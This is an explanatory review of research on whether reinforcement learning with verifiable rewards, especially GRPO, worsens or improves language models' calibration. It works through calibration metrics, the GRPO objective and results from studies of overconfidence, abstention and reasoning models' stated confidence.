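# Does reinforcement learning with verifiable or group-relative rewards improve or harm the calibration of language models?

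## What calibration is and how group-relative reinforcement learning works

A language model is a program that computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a piece of text. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first train it to predict the next token on a very large body of text, producing a pretrained model. Most then train it further on examples of good answers. Since 2024 many have added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

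That last stage raises accuracy in mathematics, programming and other subjects where a computer can check the result. Researchers disagree about what it does to the model's confidence. A model that is right 80% of the time is far more useful if its confidence is low on the other 20%, because a person can then check only those answers.

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the frequency of being right. Suppose a model gives ten answers, each with a confidence of 70%. If seven of the ten are right, the model is calibrated on them. If only four are right it is overconfident, and if all ten are right it is underconfident. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put the condition formally:

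$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the correct answer and $\hat{P}$ the model's confidence. Calibration requires that a share $p$ of the answers with confidence $p$ be correct. A model is overconfident on a test set if its average confidence is higher than its accuracy.

Under this definition, an inaccurate model can still be perfectly calibrated, for example if it answers three in ten questions correctly and gives each answer 30% confidence. Accuracy scores therefore don't measure calibration, and the companies that build the largest models publish little about it beyond those scores. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found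 that none reported calibration. Most of the evidence comes from academic groups working with smaller open models.

### Three ways to read confidence

A weather forecaster announces one number. A language model offers several candidates for "its confidence", and they can disagree.

Token-probability confidence is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens as it writes. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole sequence. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the product is 0.65. Longer answers get smaller products, so many researchers take the geometric mean instead, which here is 0.87. Token probabilities are harder to interpret for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) averaged the probabilities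 of the answer tokens alone and found the result inflated, because the model typically commits to its answer during the working, which makes the answer tokens highly predictable.

Verbalised confidence is a number, or a phrase such as "highly likely", that the model writes when asked how sure it is. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, had models choose one of ten bands, from "almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). Researchers can use this method on models whose internal probabilities are not public, and it measures the confidence an ordinary user would see. The stated confidence also depends on how the researcher words the request.

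Agreement confidence is measured by asking a model the same question several times and counting how often it gives the same answer. If seven of ten sampled responses reach the same answer, that answer has a confidence of 0.7. This requires generating ten responses instead of one, and a method for deciding when two differently worded answers are the same.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared two measures of a model's confidence: agreement among ten sampled answers, and verbalised confidence, a number the model states. Neither was better calibrated in every case. For GPT-3.5-turbo on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, verbalised confidence had about half the calibration error of agreement (0.068 against 0.140, on a measure defined below). For Claude 1 on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, agreement had the lower error (0.216 against 0.265).

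Papers also use the same label for different measures. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "token probability" to mean the probabilities of the digits in the model's written confidence figure, and "self-consistency" to mean the average written confidence among the responses that share the majority answer. Both measures combine signals described above. Readers can't fully interpret a confidence result without knowing how the confidence was measured.

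### Three measures, worked on ten answers

Each of the usual measures uses a confidence and an outcome for each answer, where the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The following ten answers are an example.

| Answer | Confidence | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
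| 6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |

Accuracy is 0.60 and average confidence is 0.75, so the model is overconfident by 0.15.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the $N$ answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin $B_m$ weighted by its size:

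$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The bin at 0.9 has an accuracy of 0.8, a gap of 0.1. The bin at 0.6 has an accuracy of 0.4, a gap of 0.2. Each holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. This equals the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy only because both bins are overconfident. If one were underconfident, ECE would be larger than that difference. ECE also depends on the number of bins (ten is common) and where their edges fall.

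The Brier score is the mean of the last column:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence and $y_i$ the outcome. The column sums to 2.25, so the score is 0.225. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability. The algebra is short. If an answer has a true chance $p$ of being right and the model reports $c$, the expected squared difference is

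$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term vanishes only when $c = p$. No choice of $c$ can remove the second term, which is largest for answers that are right half the time. (Some researchers have made proper scoring rules part of the training reward, with disputed effects on accuracy.)

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half:

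$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

Six correct and four wrong answers form 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. In 12 pairs, the correct answer has confidence 0.9 and the wrong one 0.6. In 10 they tie, and in 2 the wrong answer has the higher confidence. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71, where 0.5 would be no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so subtracting 0.3 from each would not change it.

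Now keep the ten outcomes and change only the confidences.

| Confidence on answers 1–5 | Confidence on answers 6–10 | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.384 | 0.50 |

A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.60 has an ECE of zero if 60% of its answers are correct. But its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check, because right and wrong answers get the same score, and its AUROC is 0.5. Tian and colleagues note the extreme case of random guessing on two-way questions, where a constant 50% confidence gives perfect ECE.

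The constant model has a lower ECE than the original model with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 (0 versus 0.15), but it does worse on the Brier score and AUROC. The original model's miscalibration adds 0.025 to its Brier score, but separating the answers into a better and a worse group lowers the score by 0.04. A researcher could therefore call either model better calibrated, depending on the metric.

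The literature makes this worse by using "calibration" inconsistently. Yoon and colleagues count ECE, Brier score and AUROC as calibration metrics. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say AUROC measures ranking rather than calibration. They are right under the definition above, though ranking may be more valuable to a user who wants to know which answers to distrust.

### The reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces a response, the response receives a numerical score called the reward, and training makes responses with higher rewards more likely. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward came from a second model trained on people's preferences between responses. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a variant that replaces this second model with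 an automatic check.

The check can take several forms. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, lists comparison with a known answer, running generated code against tests, and checking that the output meets a stated constraint such as a format. In the standard case the reward for a response $y$ to a question with correct answer $y^*$ is

$$R(y, y^*) = 1 \text{ if } y \text{ matches } y^*, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

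This formula does not include the model's confidence. A correct answer earns 1 even if it was a lucky guess, and a wrong answer earns 0 whether the model's confidence was 55% or 99%.

### One step of GRPO

A reward of 1 is less informative on an easy question, where every response earns it, than on a hard one, where few do. Training algorithms therefore use the advantage, an estimate of how much better a response is than the model's average on that question. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which estimates this average from a group of responses to the same question. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), most RLVR systems now use GRPO.

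Suppose the group has $G = 8$ responses to one mathematics problem, and the checker marks three of them correct. The rewards are three 1s and five 0s. Their mean is 3/8 = 0.375, and their standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484. GRPO computes the advantage of response $i$ as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Each correct response gets (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77. The eight advantages sum to zero. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage, so an unnecessary step in a correct solution gets the same +1.29 as the decisive step.

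With 0/1 rewards, the advantages depend only on the share $p$ of correct responses. Mroueh derives them as √((1−p)/p) for a correct response and −√(p/(1−p)) for a wrong one, so rare outcomes move the model most. If one response in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65. If seven are correct, each gets +0.38 and the one wrong response gets −2.65. If all eight earn the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this holds even when every response is wrong.

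The update then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers the others. GRPO maximises

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\min\bigl(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\bigr) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

where $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the model as it now stands, divided by its probability when the response was sampled.

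The clip function limits how far one batch of responses can move the model. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.50 at sampling. If the token belongs to a correct response, the upward push stops once its probability passes 0.60, and if it belongs to a wrong response, the downward push stops once its probability falls below 0.40. The next batch starts from the new probabilities, so clipping slows the growth of token-probability confidence but doesn't cap it. A token that successful responses keep using can climb from 0.50 to 0.60, then to 0.72, and on towards 1.

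The last term is an optional penalty. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference copy, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. *DeepSeekMath* used a $\beta$ of 0.04. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that many RLVR projects have since dropped the penalty, and Damani and colleagues trained without it. If the starting model was well calibrated, dropping the penalty removes one of the few parts of the objective that would keep its probabilities close to their original values.

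*DeepSeekMath* also gives an early clue about how such training affects the spread of a model's answers. It compares many responses per problem from a 7-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning. After training, the majority answer was right more often, but the chance that at least one response was right did not rise. The paper concludes that training had mostly raised the probability of correct answers the model could already produce.

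Two similar algorithms that recur in the debate differ from GRPO mainly in how they calculate the advantage. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm from which GRPO takes its clipping, trains a second network to predict the reward from each point in the response and subtracts that prediction. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which *Back to Basics* (2024) applied to language models, subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group and does not divide the result. In the example above, RLOO would give a correct response 1 − 2/7 = +0.71 and a wrong one 0 − 3/7 = −0.43.

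### The question, stated precisely

Whether this kind of training harms calibration depends on the model used for comparison, the confidence signal, the metric and the test questions.

Damani and colleagues compare a trained model with the pretrained model it started from. Yoon and colleagues compare reasoning models with instruction-tuned models from the same families, and such pairs can differ in more than reinforcement learning. The same system could be worse calibrated than its pretrained model but better calibrated than the instruction-tuned one.

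The choice of confidence signal matters because GRPO acts directly on token probabilities, while a plain 0/1 correctness reward does not target verbalised confidence, so any change in it is a side effect. ECE and AUROC can also lead to opposite conclusions, as the ten answers above show. The choice of questions can reverse the result as well. In Damani and colleagues' experiment with HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, ordinary RLVR lowered ECE on held-out questions of that kind but raised it on average across six other datasets.

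Researchers disagree about how reinforcement learning affects calibration. Damani and colleagues argue that rewarding only correctness makes models overconfident, as do Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. Yoon and colleagues argue that models trained to reason at length express their confidence better than their non-reasoning counterparts, which they found in 33 of 36 comparisons. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, argue that the harm to calibration comes from a particular design choice, GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Their evidence comes from tasks in which the model had to predict the probability of an uncertain outcome.

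## The view that rewarding only correctness makes models overconfident

A 0/1 correctness reward does not penalize misplaced confidence, and several groups argue that training on it alone makes models overconfident. Ma and colleagues write that after reinforcement learning, "these systems often become overly confident in their answers, even when they are wrong".

According to this view, each update raises the probability of the tokens in rewarded responses. Over thousands of problems, these updates concentrate the model's probability on fewer and fewer continuations. This also happens on problems the model gets wrong, so confidence rises for right and wrong answers alike. In the extreme case, every answer has a confidence close to 1, and confidence no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

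This view holds that average confidence grows faster than accuracy and that confidence gets worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Either claim could be true without the other. The published evidence for the second is stronger, though it comes almost entirely from mathematics.

### Confidence and accuracy in one GRPO run

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model that its developer had already post-trained. They ran it in "non-thinking" mode, in which it writes a short solution instead of a long chain of reasoning. The training problems came from DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They used plain GRPO with eight responses per problem and no Kullback–Leibler penalty, and the main results come from step 120.

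The model's average token-probability confidence on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), measured over repeated samples to steady the estimates, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, which is a drop in standard deviation from about 0.08 to about 0.03. Almost every response therefore ended up with a confidence just below 1, although the trained model got fewer than half the answers right.

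The paper's formula for this confidence multiplies the token probabilities together, which is unlikely to give an average of 0.88. For a response of 500 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, the product is only 0.007. Ma and colleagues probably averaged over the tokens in some way, such as with a geometric mean.

Higher confidence is a fault only if accuracy doesn't rise with it. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose 15 points, from 27.5% to 42.5%, while confidence rose by about 10. The difference between average confidence and accuracy therefore shrank from about 0.61 to about 0.56. On these figures, the model was extremely overconfident before training and slightly less so afterwards. Ma and colleagues base their claim that overconfidence grew on positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy and which rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Their confidence figures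 also fit poorly with the ECE they report for the same exam. ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, yet before training it was 0.461 and the difference was about 0.61. The two may come from different calculations.

The AUROC results support the view better. The table gives each value before and after GRPO. The accuracy column comes from the runs that used token probabilities.

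| Test set | Accuracy | AUROC, token probabilities | AUROC, verbalised confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.7% → 90.4% | 0.743 → 0.726 | 0.566 → 0.475 |
| AIME 2024 | 27.5% → 42.5% | 0.750 → 0.736 | 0.674 → 0.556 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0% → 29.2% | 0.796 → 0.742 | 0.612 → 0.568 |
| AMC 2023 | 63.2% → 76.1% | 0.832 → 0.850 | 0.567 → 0.519 |
| AMC 2024 | 49.4% → 63.9% | 0.759 → 0.693 | 0.627 → 0.544 |
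| Average, as printed | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.796 → 0.749 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and AMC stands for the American Mathematics Competitions.

AUROC from token probabilities fell by 0.047, according to the reported averages. But the five starting values in that column average 0.776, not the reported 0.796, which would make the fall 0.027. AUROC rose on AMC 2023. The samples are also small: AIME has 30 problems a year, so four responses to each make 120, and chance alone can easily move AUROC by 0.05 in a sample of that size. The change from 0.750 to 0.736 on AIME 2024 therefore means little by itself.

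Verbalised confidence deteriorated more clearly. AUROC fell by 0.044 to 0.118 on all five test sets, and the final average of 0.532 is barely better than chance. On MATH-500 it ended at 0.475, so wrong answers tended to come with slightly higher stated confidence than right ones. Plain GRPO doesn't train stated confidence, so the decline is a side effect, but it is serious for users who rely on those figures.

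Ma and colleagues also tried to repair the model's confidence after training. They fitted a small neural network that took the model's 20 highest token log-probabilities as input and predicted how often the model would solve a given problem. Its average AUROC was only 0.575, and they concluded that reinforcement learning had distorted the model's internal representations. The test does not establish this, because the network's inputs were output probabilities, not internal representations. The same trained model's ordinary token-probability confidence reached an AUROC of 0.749, so the weak result could simply reflect a poor classifier.

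The same paper contains a counterexample to any general claim that correctness rewards worsen ranking. In a separate experiment Ma and colleagues trained on programming tasks for about 90 steps and tested on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and HumanEval+, a set of short functions to complete. AUROC rose on all three test sets:

| Test set | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 22.8% → 32.0% | 0.634 → 0.693 |
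| LiveCodeBench v6 | 19.6% → 27.8% | 0.659 → 0.788 |
| HumanEval+ | 90.2% → 94.4% | 0.802 → 0.821 |

The paper doesn't name the confidence signal behind these figures, so they can't be matched to either column of the mathematics table. Still, under the same kind of reward, the model became more accurate and its confidence better separated correct programs from incorrect ones.

### Separating good and bad attempts at the same question

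An AUROC calculated over a whole test set mixes two abilities. A model can score well because it is less confident on hard questions, or because it is less confident in its wrong attempts at a given question.

Suppose a model attempts an easy question eight times and gets seven right, then attempts a hard question eight times and gets one right. It gives every attempt at the easy question a confidence of 0.9 and every attempt at the hard one 0.5. Over all 16 attempts, its AUROC is 0.875. Within each question, it is 0.5, because the right and wrong attempts have the same confidence. A user could use these confidences to tell which question the model is more likely to get wrong, but not to choose among the eight attempts at one question.

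In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model's confidence distinguishes right from wrong responses to the same question. They measured confidence by perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so lower perplexity means higher confidence. For each question, they estimated the chance that a right response had lower perplexity than a wrong one, then averaged these estimates across questions.

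They trained two pretrained mathematics models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on 20,000 DeepScaleR problems with eight responses to each. During GRPO training, accuracy rose while the within-question measure fell steadily on AIME 2024 and 2025. The same happened with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a related method that applies clipping to whole responses instead of single tokens. On AIME 2025, the conventionally trained baselines scored 0.63 (1.5B) and 0.54 (7B) on the within-question measure. A score of 0.54 means that picking the attempt with the lower perplexity is hardly better than picking at random.

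For their GRPO runs, Wang, Lou and colleagues removed both the Kullback–Leibler penalty and the division by the standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec blame that division for overconfidence, but it can't have caused the decline in these runs because they didn't use it. The runs don't show whether keeping the division would have made the decline worse.

They show the decline as curves and give no starting values in the text, so its size is hard to compare with the changes Ma and colleagues tabulate. The questions behind the average can also change during training, because a question contributes useful pairs only if the model gets it right on some attempts and wrong on others. As accuracy improves, some questions drop out because the model always solves them, and others enter because it has started to solve them sometimes. This shift may explain part of the decline.

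The loss matters when models can decline to answer. Wang, Lou and colleagues let models skip questions when their confidence fell below a threshold, which the researchers varied. When both answered the same share of questions, the GRPO models were right less often than models that had similar overall accuracy but were trained with a method that takes confidence into account.

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared the probabilities that models assign to right and wrong responses. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, sampling 16 responses to each, and calculated the responses' average log-probability per token before and after training. Before training, right responses generally had higher probabilities than wrong ones. After training, both probabilities had risen and the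 gap between them had narrowed, as the overconfidence view predicts. They found the same pattern with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model.

Jin and colleagues also varied entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens and normally drops during this kind of training. They added an entropy term to the training objective, with one setting that pushed entropy down and two that held it up. The setting that pushed entropy down produced the largest rise in confidence and the narrowest gap between right and wrong responses. Plain GRPO came next, followed by the weaker and then the stronger of the settings that held entropy up. This ordering is better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison, but Jin and colleagues describe the link between entropy and miscalibration only as a potential correlation.

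The gap can narrow without the ranking getting worse. Suppose a right response has an average log-probability of −0.20 and a wrong one has −0.40, which correspond to geometric mean token probabilities of 0.82 and 0.67. If training shrinks both log-probabilities to a quarter of their size, the means become 0.95 and 0.90. The gap falls from 0.15 to 0.05, but the right response still ranks first. If training did this to every response, AUROC wouldn't change, and multiplying the log-probabilities by four would restore the original confidences. Jin and colleagues report neither AUROC nor ECE, so their results show that confidence rises on wrong answers but not that the ranking gets worse. The within-question curves of Wang, Lou and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence, for the same 7-billion-parameter starting model.

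### Whether any run shows a sharp rise in calibration error

The clearest demonstration of this view would be a large rise in ECE after training a well-calibrated pretrained model with rewards for correctness alone. A non-exhaustive search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no such result.

Several runs meet only part of the description. Wang, Lou and colleagues started from pretrained models, as did Jin and colleagues, but neither group reported ECE. Damani and colleagues also started from a pretrained model and did report ECE, but it fell on the kind of question used in training and rose only on other kinds. Bereket and Leskovec report high ECE for GRPO, but their table compares models trained with different algorithms, not one model before and after training. Ma and colleagues started from a post-trained model, and its average ECE on the mathematics tests fell.

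Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) did find a rise in ECE in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*. They applied GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. Accuracy over five mathematics test sets rose from 54.3% to 62.1%, and average ECE rose from 0.101 to 0.130.

That rise is modest, and much of it is underconfidence. On MATH-500, where ECE rose the most (from 0.132 to 0.203), positive calibration error was zero both before and after, so all of the error was underconfidence. On AIME 2025 all of the error was overconfidence, and it grew from 0.155 to 0.195. Averaged over the five sets, positive calibration error barely changed, from 0.066 to 0.065. Outside mathematics, ECE fell on all three test sets, including from 0.336 to 0.154 on LogiQA, which tests logical reasoning.

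That experiment also used a confidence signal other than the usual three. Wang, Zuo and colleagues trained a probe, a small network that uses the model's internal state to predict whether the answer will be right, and updated it alongside the model. The probe's errors depend on how well it learned as well as on changes in the model, so the result is weak evidence about token probabilities or stated confidence.

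One possible reason for the lack of sharp rises is that many starting models are already badly overconfident. Ma and colleagues tested a range of models on two AMC sets before applying any reinforcement learning of their own, and every one had an ECE above 0.3. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) describes a starting model whose confidence was already close to 1 on most answers. This left little room for confidence to rise, so GRPO barely changed it, although accuracy improved. Supervised fine-tuning brought ECE down to around 7% on CSQA, a set of commonsense questions, and about 4% on a content moderation task, but improved accuracy less than GRPO did. In that case GRPO failed to correct existing overconfidence, but the evidence doesn't show that it created any.

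The evidence from training that starts with pretrained models is also limited. Jin and colleagues planned to train the pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B, but switched to the instruction-tuned version because the pretrained one often produced endlessly repeating text, which made training slow and unstable. Their pretrained results therefore come from one Qwen model, and those of Wang, Lou and colleagues come from two closely related ones. These results may not carry over to other model families.

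### Refusal of unanswerable questions

Some supporters of this view cite models' behaviour as evidence, rather than their confidence scores. Some questions have no correct answer because they omit necessary information or rest on a false premise. A model that recognises this should abstain, for example by saying it doesn't know. If rewarding only correctness makes models overconfident, it should also make them abstain less often on these questions.

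*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises, subjective interpretations or outdated information. Fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average. Abstention also got worse in mathematics and science, which developers explicitly train these models on. Larger models did little better than smaller ones.

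AbstentionBench covers a wide range of questions, but it can't isolate the effect of the reward. Fine-tuning for reasoning can include supervised training on worked solutions as well as reinforcement learning, and either could teach a model to always produce an answer.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, come closer to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning because they tested the same models before and after it. They trained four models on DeepScaleR problems, using PPO rather than GRPO. Two of the starting models were pretrained (Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) and two were instruction-tuned (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). The prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

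The reward explains why a model would learn not to refuse. On an answerable problem, a correct answer earned 1, and a wrong answer or a refusal earned 0. An attempt with a chance $p$ of being right therefore has an expected reward of $p$, so even a guess with a 1% chance of success scores better than a refusal. If every training problem has an answer, refusing never earns anything, and training makes it rarer.

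Shi and colleagues measured refusal on three sets of unanswerable questions: 600 math word problems from UMWP, 1,032 factual questions from SelfAware, and 246 human-checked problems from their own set, Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM). They made SUM by having OpenAI's o3-mini model alter DeepScaleR problems. In one original problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers beginning with 1, the remaining numbers average 35 7/17, and the solver must find the erased number, which is 7. The altered version omits that the list begins with 1, so many answers are possible. A model from standard training assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

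Refusal rates fell for all four models on all three sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% after. Shi and colleagues report falls of more than 80% in some cases, but the models' average refusal rates on unanswerable questions were already low before training, between 0 and 20%.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave the model a reward of 1 for refusing them. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions each model refused after standard training and after training on this mixture.

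| Starting model | UMWP | SelfAware | SUM test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (pretrained) | 0.01 / 0.81 | 0.01 / 0.94 | 0.01 / 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (pretrained) | 0.00 / 0.04 | 0.16 / 0.35 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.08 / 0.85 | 0.09 / 0.99 | 0.02 / 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 / 0.79 | 0.01 / 0.70 | 0.00 / 0.75 |

A small change in what earned a reward made three of the models go from refusing almost none of the questions to refusing most of them. The smallest model needed a larger share of unanswerable problems, 30% or more, before it learned to refuse. Accuracy on answerable math problems mostly dropped by 1 to 5 percentage points, and by up to 10 on a 40-question AMC set.

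The improvement on factual questions may be smaller than it looks. Shi and colleagues' eight test sets include no answerable factual questions, so a model could reach a refusal rate of 0.99 on SelfAware either by recognising unanswerable questions or by refusing nearly every factual question.

Less abstention is related to miscalibration but different from it, because whether a model answers depends on a threshold as well as on its confidence. A rise in confidence can cause both. Suppose a model refuses whenever its confidence is below 0.5. If training raises its confidence on an unanswerable question from 0.4 to 0.7, the model becomes more overconfident and also stops refusing.

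But training can also remove refusals without changing a model's confidence. A model might have 2% confidence in its answer to an unanswerable question and give it anyway, because only answering has ever earned a reward. That confidence is almost exactly right, since no answer to the question can be correct. Conversely, a model could refuse every unanswerable question and still be poorly calibrated, attaching 95% confidence to answers that are right 60% of the time.

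*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) offers some evidence that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved but don't explicitly refuse when it can't. If so, a low refusal rate doesn't by itself show that a model's confidence is wrong. Shi and colleagues counted refusals and didn't measure confidence. Their experiment therefore shows that correctness rewards suppress "I don't know", but not whether the models also became more confident in the answers they gave instead.

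## The view that reasoning training leaves confidence no worse, or improves it

A model that reasons at length can try a second approach, find a mistake or flag a guess before it answers. Yoon and colleagues argue that this gives reasoning models a better basis for estimating whether their answers are correct, so their stated confidence is more accurate than that of non-reasoning models. A weaker version of the view is that training on correctness rewards does not make confidence less accurate.

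Comparisons between reasoning models and ordinary models support the stronger claim, that reasoning training improves calibration, but they mostly measure the effect of reasoning at length rather than of the reward. Fewer studies compare models before and after training with the reward, and their results conflict.

### Reasoning models against ordinary models

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models, all with about 32 billion parameters, with instruction-tuned models from the same families. They compared R1-Distill-Qwen, OR1-Preview and QwQ with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, because all three descend from Qwen2.5-32B. They compared GLM-Z1 with GLM-4, and EXAONE-Deep with EXAONE-3.5-Instruct. The sixth model, Qwen3-32B, can answer with or without long reasoning, so they compared its "thinking" mode with its non-thinking mode.

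The questions came from six sets of 1,000 each. TriviaQA and NonambigQA test factual knowledge. The other four sets are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro, two collections of hard multiple-choice questions. Every model had the same instructions to solve the problem, assess the answer, and then pick one of ten confidence bands. R1-Distill-Qwen, OR1-Preview and GLM-Z1 tended to skip the assessment, so the researchers inserted a sentence that started it.

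A reasoning model won a comparison only if it beat its counterpart on all three of ECE, Brier score and AUROC. The researchers counted 33 wins in 36 comparisons, and in the other three the reasoning model had the lower AUROC. Their full results contain a fourth exception on MMLU-Pro mathematics, where R1-Distill-Qwen had a worse ECE than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (0.105 against 0.094), so the correct count appears to be 32.

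The table gives the results on factual questions, with the ordinary model's value first.

| Reasoning model | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| OR1-Preview | 0.129 → 0.052 | 0.769 → 0.795 | 0.297 → 0.219 | 0.720 → 0.759 |
| QwQ | 0.129 → 0.063 | 0.769 → 0.807 | 0.297 → 0.226 | 0.720 → 0.757 |
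| GLM-Z1 | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
| EXAONE-Deep | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.721 → 0.743 |

Factual questions are the most informative here because long reasoning does little for accuracy on them. ECE often falls because a model gets more answers right, but higher accuracy can't explain these gains. GLM-Z1 was less accurate than GLM-4 on NonambigQA (57% against 64%), yet it had lower ECE and higher AUROC.

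The ordinary models' main fault was that they gave almost every answer a confidence rating near the top of the scale. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct chose one of the two highest confidence bands for more than 80% of its answers. R1-Distill-Qwen used a wider range, though its confidence seldom fell below 55%.

Yoon and colleagues attribute the three cases where reasoning models had lower AUROC to the multiple-choice format. An ordinary model tended to state 95% confidence when the answer it had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it had to choose the nearest one. They call this advantage unearned, though finding a matching option is real evidence that an answer is correct. Open-ended questions don't provide that evidence.

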